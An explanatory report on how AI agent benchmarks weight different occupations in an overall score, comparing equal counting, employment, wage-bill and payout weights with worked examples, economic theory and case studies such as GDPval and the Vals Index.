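# Weighting AI agent benchmarks by wages, employment or task payouts

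## How a benchmark score combines different kinds of work

An agent benchmark is a fixed set of tasks that an AI system must carry out on its own, with a rule for scoring the results. The system is usually a language model joined to software that lets it open files, run programs and work through many steps. *Work Agents* (Xu, Du and colleagues, 2026), a survey of such systems, calls that software the harness and counts the model and harness together as the agent. Benchmarks of professional work take their tasks from what employers and clients pay people to do, such as building a financial model in a spreadsheet or researching a point of law. Most produce a single overall score. If the tasks span several professions, someone has to decide how much each profession counts towards that score.

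The weight of a task or occupation is the share of the total score that it determines. Weights can come from labor statistics, from the price a client paid for the work, or from a rule that every task counts the same. The choice matters because AI systems are better at some kinds of work than others. *AlphaEval* (Lu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 94 tasks supplied by seven companies, using models current in early 2026. Scores by field ranged from 30.0 out of 100 in human resources to 62.0 in technology research. Depending on the weights, the same results can produce any total between those two scores.

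### The weighted average

Write d for any one occupation in the benchmark. Let s(d) be the system's success in that occupation, for instance the percentage of its tasks that the system completed acceptably, and let w(d) be the occupation's weight. The total is then

S = Σ w(d) × s(d)

where the sum runs over every occupation in the test, no weight is negative, and the weights sum to one. Longjohn, Gopalan and Casleton (2025), in *Statistical Uncertainty Quantification for Aggregate Performance Metrics in Machine Learning Benchmarks*, give the same formula with tasks in place of occupations. They add that a model with a poor overall rank can come out ahead once certain tasks weigh more.

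If success in one occupation changes and nothing else does, S changes by that amount times the occupation's weight, w(d). A 10-point improvement in an occupation with a weight of 0.2 adds 2 points to S. Because S is a weighted sum, a good result in one occupation can offset a bad one in another, so different mixes of successes and failures can produce the same S.

A working example is Vals AI's *Vals Index* (2026), which covers finance, coding, law and tax and weights each by its sector's share of US economic output:

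S = (8.0 × finance + 5.6 × coding + 1.2 × law + 0.5 × tax) / 15.3

Dividing by 15.3 makes the weights sum to one. Finance gets 52% of the weight, coding 37%, law 8% and tax 3%. On November 25, 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 led the index with 70.1%, just ahead of Google's Gemini 4 Neon at 69.2%. If the four sectors counted equally, the published component scores would give Fable 52.3% and Neon 59.5%. Neon scores much higher than Fable in law and tax, which together get only 11% of the weight. Vals AI calls the weighting "a vast oversimplification" of how AI might affect the economy.

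Equal weighting also requires choosing a unit, such as the benchmark or the task. The index contains eight benchmarks, three in coding and one in tax. Averaging the eight directly gives Fable 58.1% and Neon 61.7%, which halves the gap between them. Similarly, when occupations contribute different numbers of tasks, counting every task equally gives more weight to the occupations with more tasks. In this report, equal counting means giving every task the same weight, unless the text names another unit.

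### Choosing occupations and weighting them

*Welfare, Improvability, and Variance* (Haupt, Hartenstein and colleagues, 2026) separates the decision about which items to include in a total from the decision about how to weight them. People often treat these as one decision, perhaps because the formula shows only the weights. But an occupation that the designers leave out has a weight of zero, whatever principle they use to weight the rest.

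On May 4, 2026, Vals AI removed law from the Vals Index because the index's one legal benchmark no longer separated the models from each other. Law came back on August 13 with two new benchmarks. Its weight was zero for the three months in between, though the legal sector's share of the economy had not changed. The remaining weights had to sum to one again, so finance and coding each gained about 9% in weight without anyone deciding that they had become more important.

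Agent benchmarks cover occupations very unevenly. In *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?*, Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues (2026) used a language model to match tasks from 43 agent benchmarks to American occupations. The benchmarks focused mostly on computer and mathematical work, which employs 7.6% of US workers. Management accounted for 1.4% of the matched examples and legal work for 0.3%, although the researchers estimate that 88% of management work and 70% of legal work is digital. They attribute the imbalance largely to convenience, because designers favor work with instructions that are easy to write down and results that are easy to check.

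Weighting cannot fill such a gap afterwards. If a benchmark has no management tasks, it has no s(d) for management, so the designer cannot make management count for more. The designer can, however, use different principles for selecting work and for weighting it. GDPval, for example, uses wages to choose its occupations and then counts its tasks equally.

### Where the weights come from

Benchmark designers who use US labor statistics generally combine two government sources. One is O*NET, the US Department of Labor's database of occupations and their tasks. It has 1,016 occupational titles, 923 of them with full data. O*NET's *What's New?* (2026) lists release 31.0, from August 2026, as the latest update. O*NET's *Task Statements* file lists 18,838 tasks, each linked to exactly one occupation. A task counts as "core" if its relevance is at least 67% and its average importance rating is at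 least 3.0. These data help a designer decide what to include in a test of accounting work, for example.

Headcounts and pay come from the other source, the US Bureau of Labor Statistics' Occupational Employment and Wage Statistics survey (OEWS). The Bureau's *Occupational Employment and Wages* (2026) reports about 830 occupations, 155.5 million jobs and mean annual pay of $69,770 for May 2025. Wang and colleagues joined O*NET and OEWS using the government's standard occupational codes, which both sources share. The match is imperfect because O*NET divides some occupations more finely than OEWS does.

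A designer can compute two kinds of weight from OEWS. The first is employment share, which is an occupation's share of all workers. The second is the occupation's share of the combined wage bill, where each occupation's wage bill is its number of workers multiplied by their average annual pay. The two weights can differ a lot. The Bureau of Labor Statistics counts 3.9 million fast food and counter workers, who earn $32,150 on average, and 3.5 million general and operations managers, who earn $134,940. The fast food workers get slightly more weight by employment, but the managers get almost four times as much by wage bill, at roughly $473 billion a year against $125 billion.

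Multiplying headcount by average pay gives total pay only if the average is the mean. Wang and colleagues used median salaries, which is a usable approximation but underestimates total pay where a minority of high earners pulls the mean above the median. Across all US occupations, the mean hourly wage is $33.54 and the median is $24.51.

OEWS also leaves out the self-employed, the military, private household workers and most of farming, and its pay figures exclude overtime and the cost of benefits. Any weights built on it have the same gaps. OEWS reports what an accountant earns, but not how much of that pay is for preparing tax returns, so researchers who need weights for tasks within an occupation need another source. In *Working with AI*, Tomlinson, Jaffe and colleagues (2025) derived theirs from O*NET's ratings of how much each task matters to the job.

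Payout weighting uses no occupational statistics. It weights each task by the price a client paid a human to do it, divided by the sum of all the prices. SWE-Lancer and the Remote Labor Index both draw on freelance jobs with known prices, a kind of work that OEWS mostly misses. If nobody paid for the exact task, a designer can estimate its price. *OmegaUse-OfficeVal* (Zhou, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) priced 100 office tasks, using practitioners' prices where they had named one and expert estimates otherwise. It also recorded how long people needed for each task, 2.32 hours on average, so the tasks can be weighted by time as well. The average price was only $6.86, but the weights depend only on the ratios between prices. Zhou and colleagues found that the model with the best unweighted average was not necessarily the one that succeeded at the most valuable tasks.

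Equal counting needs no outside data, which may be why it often passes for the absence of a weighting scheme. Haupt and colleagues point out that it implicitly treats every item as equally valuable. Their paper also complicates the idea that a weight should simply equal an item's value. AI companies work to raise whatever a benchmark rewards, so the weights act as incentives too. In the simplest version of their model, an item with value w should get the weight

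v = w × x / (x + r × s)

where x is how readily effort improves the result, s is how much the score varies by chance, and r is the company's aversion to risk. An item whose score is mostly noise gets less weight than its value would suggest, because effort spent on it is a gamble. If r × s is as large as x, the weight is half the value.

### An example with three occupations

An imaginary economy has ten programmers, fifty clerks and one security researcher, whose job is to find flaws in software before attackers do. An AI system takes a test with the same number of tasks for each of the three occupations.

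| Occupation | Workers | Annual pay | AI success | Weight by equal counting | Weight by employment | Weight by wage bill |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Programmers | 10 | $150,000 | 80% | 33.3% | 16.4% | 41.1% |
| Clerks | 50 | $40,000 | 50% | 33.3% | 82.0% | 54.8% |
| Security researcher | 1 | $150,000 | 90% | 33.3% | 1.6% | 4.1% |
| **Total score** | | | | **73.3%** | **55.6%** | **64.0%** |

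In the wage-bill column, the programmers together earn $1.5 million, the clerks $2 million and the researcher $150,000, for a total of $3.65 million. Multiplying each amount by the success rate for that occupation gives $1.2 million, $1 million and $135,000. These add up to $2.335 million, or 64.0% of the total. The employment score uses numbers of workers instead of dollars. Here the sum is 8 plus 25 plus 0.9, or 33.9, which is 55.6% of the 61 workers.

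Equal counting gives the highest score here because the system does worst at the most common job. With different success rates, the order could change, so equal counting does not always give the highest score.

If the system lost all its ability at security research and kept everything else, its score under equal counting would fall by 30 points, to 43.3%. Its employment score would fall by only 1.5 points, from 55.6% to 54.1%, and its wage-bill score by 3.7. A reader who saw only the employment score might well take the drop for noise.

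Leaving the security researcher out of the test changes the scores again, to 65.0% with equal weights, 55.0% when weighted by employment and 62.9% when weighted by wage bill. These scores are the same however well the system does security research.

### Economic questions and risk questions

Whether a fall of 1.5 points is the right answer depends on what the score is for. A reader may want to know how much paid work AI could do. Tomlinson and colleagues worked on a question of this kind when they matched 200,000 conversations with Microsoft's Copilot chatbot to O*NET work activities to estimate which occupations AI is most useful for. Employment and wages are clearly relevant to such questions, but a weighted score is only a first step towards answering them. Xu and colleagues caution that weighted scores still measure performance and should not be treated as measures of economic return.

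A reader may instead want to know whether AI could cause serious harm or help someone else cause it. Wages and headcounts describe the labor market and were not meant to measure this harm, which can fall on people who aren't buying or selling any work. Haupt and colleagues based their values on what workers want from AI. They call this a normative choice and list safety effects on third parties among the things it leaves out.

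For a system in the invented economy that fails completely at security research, raising its success rate there to 90% adds 3.7 points to the wage-bill score, S. Raising its success rate at clerical work from 50% to 56.75% adds the same amount, so S is 64.0% either way. If success rates can stand for shares of pay, each improvement covers $135,000 of work a year, and the two are interchangeable for the economic question. Someone asking about harm would want to know which improvement had happened, which S doesn't show.

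## The case for weighting by wages and employment

The argument for using wages to measure how much paid work AI could do is that when a task becomes cheaper, the amount an employer saves depends on how much it was spending on that task. In the imaginary economy above, a 10% saving on programming frees $150,000 a year, or 4.1% of the wage bill, while a 10% saving on security research frees $15,000, or 0.4%. A score that tracks these savings has to count programming ten times as heavily as security research, as wage-bill weights do.

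### Hulten's theorem

Cheaper programming changes what firms buy, whom they hire and what they charge, and each of those changes sets off others. Hulten's theorem, which the economist Charles Hulten published in 1978, gives conditions under which simply adding up the savings is still good enough for a whole economy. Under perfect competition, where no firm can influence the prices it pays or receives, a small improvement in one producer's efficiency raises total output by the size of the improvement times the producer's sales as a share of total output. For example, if oil sales equal 2% of output and oil producers get 1% less from the same inputs, total output falls by about 0.02% (Baqaee 2025, *How Microeconomic Disruptions Affect the Macroeconomy*).

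Under perfect competition, the knock-on effects cancel out because every buyer values one more barrel of oil at the same market price. Moving a barrel from one buyer to another therefore doesn't change total output.

For tasks, the same idea gives

productivity gain ≈ Σ c(i) × g(i)

where c(i) is task i's share of total cost and g(i) is the fraction of that cost which AI saves. If labor were the only cost, c(i) would be the task's share of the wage bill. This sum has the same form as the benchmark total S. Suppose that success at a task saves the same fraction k of its labor cost in every occupation, and that the tasks in the test represent each occupation well. Then the saving is k × S as a share of the wage bill, provided that S uses wage-bill weights. With k at 27% and the imaginary economy's wage-bill score of 64.0%, labor costs fall by 17.3%. Under employment weights or equal counting,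 a system with a higher score may save less money.

The theorem holds only under strict conditions. Market power and taxes create a gap between what a good costs to make and what buyers pay for it, so its sales misstate the value of producing more of it. The theorem also assumes that firms can adjust production smoothly. Baqaee and coauthors found that when Belgian manufacturers lose suppliers that account for 1% of costs, their unit costs rise by around 0.3%, whereas the theorem implies no effect.

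The size of the changes is probably the bigger worry for AI, because large changes alter the shares used as weights, especially where tasks depend on one another. Oil sales rose from 2% of world output in 1972 to almost 8% in 1980 after a series of supply shocks, so the same loss of efficiency did four times as much damage in 1980. Weights taken from today's wage bill describe an economy that AI has not yet changed much, and they become less accurate as it does.

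### Acemoglu's calculation and a larger one

*The simple macroeconomics of AI* (Acemoglu, 2025) used a version of the theorem to estimate AI's effect on the US economy over ten years. The calculation needs four numbers.

- Tasks that AI could affect make up 19.9% of the economy's work, weighted by wages.
- Firms would find it profitable to automate 23% of those tasks within ten years.
- AI saves 27% of the labor cost of a task. This is the average of two experiments, one with professional writers (40%) and one with customer-support agents (14%).
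- Labor accounts for 53.5% of the cost of the affected tasks.

Multiplying them gives

0.199 × 0.23 × 0.27 × 0.535 ≈ 0.0066

or a 0.66% rise in total factor productivity, which is output per unit of labor and capital combined. That is the gain for the whole decade. Acemoglu then lowers it to 0.53%, because the experiments covered tasks that are easy for AI to learn and other tasks will be harder.

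Anthropic made a similar calculation in November 2025 and got a far larger answer. It had Claude read 100,000 conversations with users and estimate how long each task would have taken without AI. The tasks averaged about 90 minutes, and Claude estimated that AI had cut the time by about 80%. Anthropic weighted each task by the share of working time that its occupation spends on it and by the occupation's share of the US wage bill. Assuming that the whole economy adopts AI over ten years, it estimated that AI would raise labor productivity by an extra 1.8% a year and total factor productivity by about 1.1% a year. The gain in total factor productivity comes to more than 11% over the decade, compared with Acemoglu's 0.66%.

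Both calculations weight each kind of work by wages, but they differ on how much time AI saves and how widely firms will use it. Acemoglu's two experiments tested AI from 2023 or earlier, so his 27% figure looks dated. Anthropic's 80% leaves out the time people spend checking and correcting the output after the conversation ends. An 80% saving is also a large change, since it makes a task five times as fast. When Anthropic (2026) later accounted for the tasks at which Claude fails, its productivity estimates fell by half, as The Decoder reported.

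Anthropic's data also cast doubt on the assumption that k is the same everywhere. The estimated time saved was about 95% for compiling information from reports but only 20% for checking diagnostic images, which experts already do quickly. A wage-bill score gives success at both equal value per dollar of wages. Multiplying each occupation's weight by its own k would give a better estimate of economic effect, but good measurements of k aren't available.

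The sum also counts only savings on work that people already do, and better measurements of k would not change that. Scientists and engineers earn a small part of the wage bill, but their discoveries can raise output in many other occupations for years. If AI speeds up their work, the savings on their salaries may be a small part of the gain.

### Counting people instead of dollars

A wage-bill weight counts people in proportion to their pay, so one programmer in the imaginary economy counts as much as 3.75 clerks. This is correct for adding up costs. But a government planning retraining or unemployment benefits needs to know how many people AI will affect. Employment shares suit this question better because they count each person equally.

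Employment weights also have some support from welfare economics. Economists often assume that a given percentage change in income matters equally to people at every income level. Suppose that AI lowers everyone's pay by 10%. The fifty clerks lose $200,000 between them and the ten programmers lose $150,000, a fairly even split in dollars. Under this assumption, though, the clerks as a group suffer five times as much harm because there are five times as many of them, so weighting by harm is the same as weighting by employment. The assumption is debatable, and it fits a pay cut better than the loss of a job.

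The choice of weights can change a result considerably. The same kind of exposure to AI can cover 52% of US work when weighted by wage bill and 42% when weighted by employment, because more of the work in well-paid jobs is exposed.

An employment share counts workers equally whether AI replaces them or makes them more productive and better paid, so it doesn't show whether they gain or lose. It also gives a part-time job the same weight as a full-time job. Wage-bill weights built on OEWS only partly correct for this, since the survey generally calculates annual pay as if each job were full-time all year.

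### How far agent benchmarks are from the labor market

Wang and colleagues compared agent benchmarks with both wages and employment. Their 43 benchmarks contain 72,342 tasks. Many of the larger benchmarks repeat similar tasks, so the researchers drew tasks in batches of five until new batches added little variety, which left 10,288 tasks. They gave GPT-5 each task's instructions and asked it to name every matching branch of a classification built from O*NET's 1,016 occupations. A task could match several branches, and the process produced 19,179 mapped examples.

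For each field, the researchers calculated the total number of workers and the approximate wage bill, which they call "capital" and base on median salaries. Another language model labeled each task in O*NET as digital or physical, which gave a digital share for every field.

Computing dominates the mapped examples despite its small share of employment, and benchmarks neglect architecture and engineering in much the same way as management and law:

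| Field | Digital share of work | Share of mapped examples |
|---|---|---|
| Management | 88% | 1.4% |
| Architecture and engineering | 71% | 0.7% |
| Legal | 70% | 0.3% |

The imbalance extends to skills. The researchers weighted each skill by its O*NET importance rating in each job. Benchmarks concentrate on getting information and working with computers, which account for 3.1% and 2.4% of employment on this measure. They largely neglect interacting with other people, which is part of most jobs.

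Benchmarks differ a lot in breadth. Wang and colleagues defined coverage as the share of categories in their classification that a benchmark's tasks reach. GDPval, with 220 tasks, covers 47.8% of the occupational categories. The Remote Labor Index covers 21.7%, based on nine projects, and SWE-Lancer, which consists of software jobs, covers 8.7%. All 43 benchmarks together cover 56.5%.

The paper gives two inconsistent accounts of how reliable the matching is. The main text reports a check of 90 examples, in which two people and the model agreed 90.9% of the time on occupational fields and 89.3% on skills. The appendix describes a check with three graduate students and 20 examples from each benchmark, and reports agreement of 92% and 93% respectively. Both accounts imply that around one match in ten is open to dispute. That is too few to explain the dominance of computing, but it could considerably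 change the figures for small fields. Legal work has only about 60 mapped examples, while a 10% dispute rate would cover some 1,900 examples across all fields. Some disputes concern what counts as computing. For example, building a music recommendation system could count as media work or as programming.

The percentages also depend on the researchers' own choice to weight every mapped example equally. WorkArena, a benchmark of office software tasks, has 16,833 tasks but contributes only 300 to the sample. ColBench, which tests collaborative programming and design, contributes 860. None of these numbers measures how much attention developers give a benchmark, and a count weighted by use might be more or less lopsided.

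### Whether benchmarks should follow the labor market

Wang and colleagues advise designers to test highly digital fields that benchmarks neglect, such as management and law, or to cover a wide range of fields. This advice is sound for a benchmark that measures economic effect, because weights cannot make up for missing tasks.

A defender of the current mix could reply that software skill is unusually useful in other fields, because an agent that writes programs well can also automate a spreadsheet or process a stack of invoices. Wang and colleagues accept that software can speed up many kinds of work but object that general programming tests miss what is particular to each field.

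In *Who Delegates to AI?*, Lee, Cheon and Kim (2026) offer some evidence for weighting by wages and employment. They collected about 888,000 files of instructions for AI agents to carry out particular jobs from GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and measured how closely the text resembled O*NET's task descriptions. The people who share such files are mostly technically skilled early adopters, yet the files span nearly the whole range of occupations. This shows that people with software skills try to hand over many kinds of work, but not that the agents do it well.

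The carry-over also seems to weaken near the top of the pay scale. The match between files and tasks rises with wages among occupations that require a bachelor's degree or less, but falls with wages among those that require a master's degree or more. Lee and colleagues suggest that this work may be harder to specify in advance, or that professionals may have more freedom to decide how fast to delegate it. A wage-bill score gives these jobs a large weight per worker, so it may overstate how much work employers actually delegate.

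Haupt and colleagues provide a way to work out what carry-over implies for the weights. Their model has a designer who publishes the weights and a developer who then decides where to spend effort. Write M(j,k) for the improvement in task j when the developer responds to one unit of weight on task k. If software training also improves management, M(management, software) is positive. The best weights are

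v = (M + rΣ)⁻¹ M w

where w lists the values of the tasks, Σ describes the random variation in scores and r is the developer's aversion to risk. This is the general form of the single-task formula given earlier.

If scores have no random variation, the formula reduces to v = w, however much skill carries over. Software tasks get no extra weight for skills that carry over to management, because the developer already earns credit for those skills on the management tasks.

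The result changes when the benchmark has no management tasks. Setting management's weight to zero in the same model, and again ignoring random variation, gives software the weight

v(software) = w(software) + w(management) × M(management, software) / M(software, software)

Suppose software has a value of 0.1 and management 0.2, and every 2 points gained in software bring 1 point in management. The best weight for software is then 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.2, or twice its own value. A heavy emphasis on software can therefore make sense while good tests of other work are missing. This is a poor reason to avoid building those tests, because the extra weight has no purpose once they exist.

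The model also shows why developers won't simply copy the labor market. They respond to both a task's weight and how cheaply they can improve it. Suppose management has a weight of 0.2 and software 0.1, but a unit of weight on software brings four times as much improvement. If progress on one doesn't carry over to the other, software still improves twice as much as management. Haupt and colleagues estimated how much such costs vary, using question-and-answer benchmarks and a model with 4 billion parameters, which is very small by current standards. For half of the questions, the cheapest way to improve was fine-tuning on example answers, at a median cost of $8,500. For 14%, it was more pretraining on large amounts of text, at a median cost of $250,000. Equal weights would push developers towards the half that fine-tuning can improve cheaply. The dollar amounts may not carry over to large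 models or agent tasks, but professional skills are unlikely to all cost the same to improve.

Wage-bill weights also direct developers' effort, because they reward automating the work on which employers spend most, whether or not that is the work people most want AI to do. Haupt and colleagues used a survey of 1,500 workers to find activities where workers welcome AI both as a help and as a replacement. By the researchers' measure, only 6% of what their benchmark questions tested fell in that group, while 27% to 29% fell in activities where workers want little or no AI involvement. The questions were equally weighted and didn't come from agent benchmarks, so the results aren't direct evidence about wage-bill weights, but they show that a benchmark can be relevant to work without testing what would benefit workers. The labor market is therefore a good guide for measuring economic effect,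 but its use in deciding what developers should build is more contestable.

A developer can also ignore the weights by choosing which benchmarks to report. Haupt and colleagues leave that problem unsolved.

### Weights from other countries

O*NET and OEWS describe the United States. Espinal Maya and Jiménez Londoño (2026) show how much that can matter in *The Delegation Divide*. They had two Claude models rate 18,796 O*NET tasks by how much of each task an AI agent could do. A task counts as delegable if an agent can complete substantial parts of it from a stated goal, even if a person must do or check the rest. They then averaged the ratings by occupation and weighted the occupations by employment in 146 countries.

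Each occupation has the same score, s(d), in every country, so the differences between countries come almost entirely from the weights, w(d).

| Place | Delegable share of working time |
|---|---|
| Singapore | 64.2% |
| United States | 51.9% |
| High-income countries | 48.7% |
| World | 35.2% |
| India | 27.8% |
| Low-income countries | 22.5% |
| Burundi | 14.7% |

Poorer countries employ more people in farming, crafts and manual labor, which a software agent cannot do. On average, a country with twice the income per person has a delegable share about 5 percentage points higher. The share of work that an agent could take over completely is very small in every country and 2.5% worldwide.

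These levels are less certain than the pattern. The world figure is 35.3% using only the ratings of the larger model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, and 51.4% using only those of Claude Haiku 5.5, a bigger gap than the one between the world and the high-income countries. The method also assumes that a job consists of the same tasks everywhere, which is doubtful for a farmer in Burundi. When the researchers replaced O*NET's tasks with a European list of job skills, the relationship between income and delegable work weakened by about a third.

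Using each country's own employment shares would correct the weights but not the savings, which also depend on local wages. Espinal Maya and Jiménez Londoño note that an agent may cost too much relative to those wages. If an agent costs $5 for a job that takes a worker an hour, using it saves 83% where workers earn $30 an hour but costs $2 more than the worker where they earn $3. The savings term g(i) in Hulten's sum therefore differs between the two countries even if the agent does the task equally well in both.

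Anyone calculating a worldwide score also has to choose between weighting by employment and weighting by wages. High-income countries have 27% of the workers in the index but a larger share of the wages. If each of those workers earned five times as much as each worker elsewhere, weighting the income groups' published averages by pay would count each of them five times as heavily and raise the world figure from 35% to about 42%.

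## The case for choosing occupations by wages and then counting tasks equally

OpenAI's GDPval uses wage bills to decide which occupations to test, but wages play almost no part in its score. The best defense of not weighting the score by wage bills is that the public version of the benchmark has only five tasks per occupation, which is too few to support heavy weights.

### How GDPval chooses occupations

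*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) started with the nine sectors that each produced more than 5% of US GDP in the second quarter of 2024. They range from real estate at 13.8% to information at 5.4%, and together they account for about 76% of GDP.

GDPval then assigns each occupation, with its entire national wage bill, to the sector that employs the most people in that occupation. General and operations managers work in every kind of business, but GDPval counts them and their $477 billion in pay under retail, and it counts office supervisors under health care.

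The researchers then removed occupations that depend on physical work. GPT-4o labeled each O*NET task as digital or not, and the researchers weighted each task by the average of its O*NET ratings for relevance, importance and frequency. They kept an occupation if digital tasks made up at least 60% of the total weight. O*NET had no ratings for 32 occupations, including software developers, so for those they counted each task equally.

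In each sector, they took the five occupations with the largest wage bills among those that passed. Retail has only four, presumably because no fifth one passed, so the total is 44 rather than 45. Workers in these occupations earn about $3 trillion a year, a little over a quarter of all the pay that OEWS covers.

The occupations were chosen by total wage bill, which can be large because an occupation employs many people, as with customer service representatives ($124 billion). The Decoder's *OpenAI says top AI models are reaching expert territory* (2025) understandably misread them as the highest-paying jobs in their sectors. Each sector is ranked separately, and only its top five occupations are included. Concierges were included with a wage bill of $1.8 billion because real estate has few large digital occupations. In professional services, the fifth occupation has a wage bill of $109 billion,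 and the sixth is left out however large its wage bill is.

The 60% cutoff is debatable too. Registered nurses meet it, though few people would call them desk workers. Up to 40% of a qualifying occupation's work can be physical, and GDPval tests none of that physical work, but the $3 trillion includes the pay for it. OpenAI's *Measuring the performance of our models on real-world tasks* (2025) calls the cutoff a starting point.

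### How wages drop out of the score

The full set of 1,320 tasks has 30 for each occupation, and the public set of 220 has five. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote the tasks, basing them on their own work. To grade a model, another professional from the same occupation compares its output with a human expert's, without knowing which is which, and picks the better one or declares a tie. Patwardhan and colleagues ran each model three times per task and had three people grade each result. The headline score is the percentage of these comparisons that the model wins or ties.

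Because every occupation has the same number of tasks, each one determines 1/44 of the score, or 2.3%. Wage-bill weights would look very different:

| Occupation | Wage bill | Weight in GDPval | Weight by wage bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| General and operations managers | $477.2 billion | 2.3% | 16.0% |
| Registered nurses | $323.1 billion | 2.3% | 10.8% |
| Software developers | $239.2 billion | 2.3% | 8.0% |
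| Lawyers | $136.7 billion | 2.3% | 4.6% |
| Private detectives and investigators | $2.4 billion | 2.3% | 0.08% |
| Concierges | $1.8 billion | 2.3% | 0.06% |

A sector's contribution to GDP doesn't affect its weight in the score either. Real estate contributes more than twice as much to GDP as information does, but each sector has five occupations and therefore makes up 11.4% of the score.

The treatment of ties can also change the total score. The research group Epoch AI charts wins alone by default and offers wins plus ties as an option. On wins alone, the score rose threefold, from 12.5% for GPT-4o to 39.0% for GPT-5. OpenAI's announcement describes this improvement as more than double in one place and more than triple in another, perhaps because it mixes the two measures.

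### Results since 2025

In the original tests, from September 2025, Claude Opus 4.1 came first of seven models, winning or tying 47.6% of comparisons. Arora (2025) reported in *GDPVAL* that GPT-5.2 had reached 70.9% by December 2025.

OpenAI said in 2025 that later versions of GDPval would have more occupations and more interactive tasks, but the newest scores still use the original 220 public tasks. These scores come from GDPval-AA, a variant run by the AI testing company Artificial Analysis. It compares models' outputs with each other and converts the results into Elo ratings, which are also used to rank chess players. In June 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) set human experts at 1000 and rated Claude Fable 5 at 1818. Under the standard Elo formula, an 818-point lead corresponds to winning about 99% of comparisons.

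The company has since changed the scale, so newer ratings aren't comparable with the earlier 1818. On Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1 Leaderboard*, Claude Opus 5.5 is rated 1866, Meta's Muse Wonder Full 1857 and Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro 1856. The margins of error are around 26 points, so the three are effectively tied.

GDPval-AA uses AI models as judges, which makes its comparison with human experts less reliable than the one in OpenAI's tests. Patwardhan and colleagues built an automated grader that agreed with human graders 66% of the time, while two human graders agreed with each other 71% of the time. The grader, itself an OpenAI model, did worse on the output of strong OpenAI models. Artificial Analysis uses a panel of judges from three different companies, which should reduce bias toward a company's own models.

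### What GDPval uses prices for

Patwardhan and colleagues priced each GDPval task by multiplying the hours an expert would need by the median hourly wage in the occupation. Prices in the full set range from $8.53 to $32,028.70, with a median of $147.31 and a mean of $391.44. These are estimates of labor cost, not amounts that clients paid.

The prices have no effect on the score. The researchers used them to estimate whether AI would save money if a professional tried the model once, reviewed the result and redid the task whenever the result wasn't good enough. The expected cost is

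C = M + R + (1 − w) × H

where M is the cost of running the model, R the cost of the review, w the model's win rate and H the cost of having the professional do the task alone. For the public tasks, H averages $361 and R averages $86. GPT-5 costs less than a dollar per task and wins 39% of the time, so

C ≈ 0.76 + 86 + 0.61 × 361 ≈ $307

which is a saving of 15%. Leaving out the review and the rework would make GPT-5 look 474 times cheaper than the professional. GPT-4o wins so rarely that using it in this way costs about $402, more than not using it at all.

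The formula uses the average win rate and the average price, so the dollar estimate also counts tasks equally. This skews the estimate because models do worse on longer tasks, which also tend to cost more. Suppose a model wins 60% of the time on a $100 task and 20% of the time on a $600 task. The averages are 40% and $350, which give $210 of rework per task. The actual figure is $260, because most of the rework falls on the expensive task. Weighting the win rates by price gives 26% instead of 40%, and the formula then produces the correct figure. GDPval's estimated savings are therefore probably too high, and it doesn't report the price-weighted win rate needed to correct them.

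### Why count tasks equally

The strongest reason to count tasks equally is that each occupation has so few of them. With five tasks in an occupation, winning one more raises its success rate by 20 points. Under equal counting, that adds 0.45 points to the total. With wage-bill weights, one extra win would add 3.2 points on a managers' task and about 0.01 on a concierges' task. Nine comparisons per task make the grading more reliable, but they don't make five tasks any more representative of what managers do. Across all 44 occupations, the public set touches 208 of the 1,470 tasks that O*NET lists, or 14%.

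Weighting by price would concentrate the score even more. The most expensive public task, at $4,114, would have 4.7% of the weight, about ten times its equal share, and the public set's score would be as precise as one from about 67 equally weighted tasks. In the full set, a single task would have 6.2% of the weight, more than 80 times its equal share. That task's price appears to come from an estimate of 605 hours at about $53 an hour. Experts reported the hours and reviewers checked them, but it's hard to estimate such a long job accurately, and an error of 100 hours would noticeably change the weights.

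Equal numbers of tasks also make the results easier to read by occupation, since no occupation has a much smaller sample than the others. Patwardhan and colleagues broke their results down by sector and occupation, and found that the strongest models came close to human experts in government, retail and wholesale trade, while every model did badly in some other sectors. Readers can calculate a wage-weighted total from the occupational results, but could not recover those results from the total alone.

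The small sample is an argument against applying wage weights to tasks spread evenly across occupations, but a much weaker one against wage weights in general, because tasks could instead be allocated in proportion to each occupation's wage bill. Of the 220 tasks, managers would then have 35 and nurses 24, and counting every task equally would give a wage-weighted score. The set would cover fewer occupations, since the concierges' share would be about a seventh of a task and several other occupations would also disappear. The sample-size argument also weakens as the set grows. With 30 tasks per occupation, one managers' task would move a wage-weighted total by about 0.5 points.

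### The "GDP" in the name

GDPval has the same number of tasks for concierges as for managers and counts each task equally, so a dollar of concierges' pay counts 265 times as much as a dollar of managers' pay. That ratio would be hard to defend on economic grounds.

The name "GDPval" makes it easier to misread the benchmark's score. OpenAI says it chose the name because it started from GDP as an economic indicator and drew the tasks from important occupations in the largest industries, which fairly describes the selection. News coverage has been less precise. In *Bots are elbowing out humans in skill at office work* (2025), Axios reported that GDP was the key indicator for the evaluations. A score of 70.9% means that a model won or tied 70.9% of comparisons on 220 self-contained tasks, and changes in the size of an occupation or sector do not affect it. Someone who has read the Axios description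 could easily take the score for a share of the economy, or at least of the work in these 44 occupations.

The name would suit a wage-weighted score better, though even that would cover only digital work that can be fully specified in advance. Patwardhan and colleagues left out tasks that involve talking to other people, using proprietary software or relying on knowledge that is hard to write down. GPT-5 did worse when they shortened the instructions to 42% of their original length and removed helpful context.

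### Other benchmarks of professional work

Weights can also apply within a task. TheAgentCompany, a benchmark from 2024, simulates a software company and gives agents 175 tasks. *ShellBench* (2026) describes its scoring as using weighted checkpoints, intermediate results that earn partial credit. If finding the right file earns one point and sending a correct report earns three, an agent that only finds the file gets a quarter of the marks. Someone has to choose these weights, and labor statistics are of little help in choosing them. MKA, another benchmark, divides tasks much more finely, with 14,284 expert-weighted criteria for 200 professional tasks.

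Sun, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Agents' Last Exam*, reject using wages even to choose the work. They grouped occupations that use similar software and removed fields where the main work isn't digital, which left 55 subdomains. Experts in these fields then submitted projects they had already completed. The benchmark has 1,490 tasks, most of them private. Software mostly grades them by checking the output against a reference. The headline score is the percentage of tasks on which the agent gets full credit.

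Wang and colleagues found that GDPval covers nearly half of their occupational categories but, by their mapping, only 16 of the 55 subdomains. Choosing the largest wage bills leaves out many smaller fields, which is a real drawback of GDPval's method, although any benchmark will look incomplete when measured against someone else's categories.

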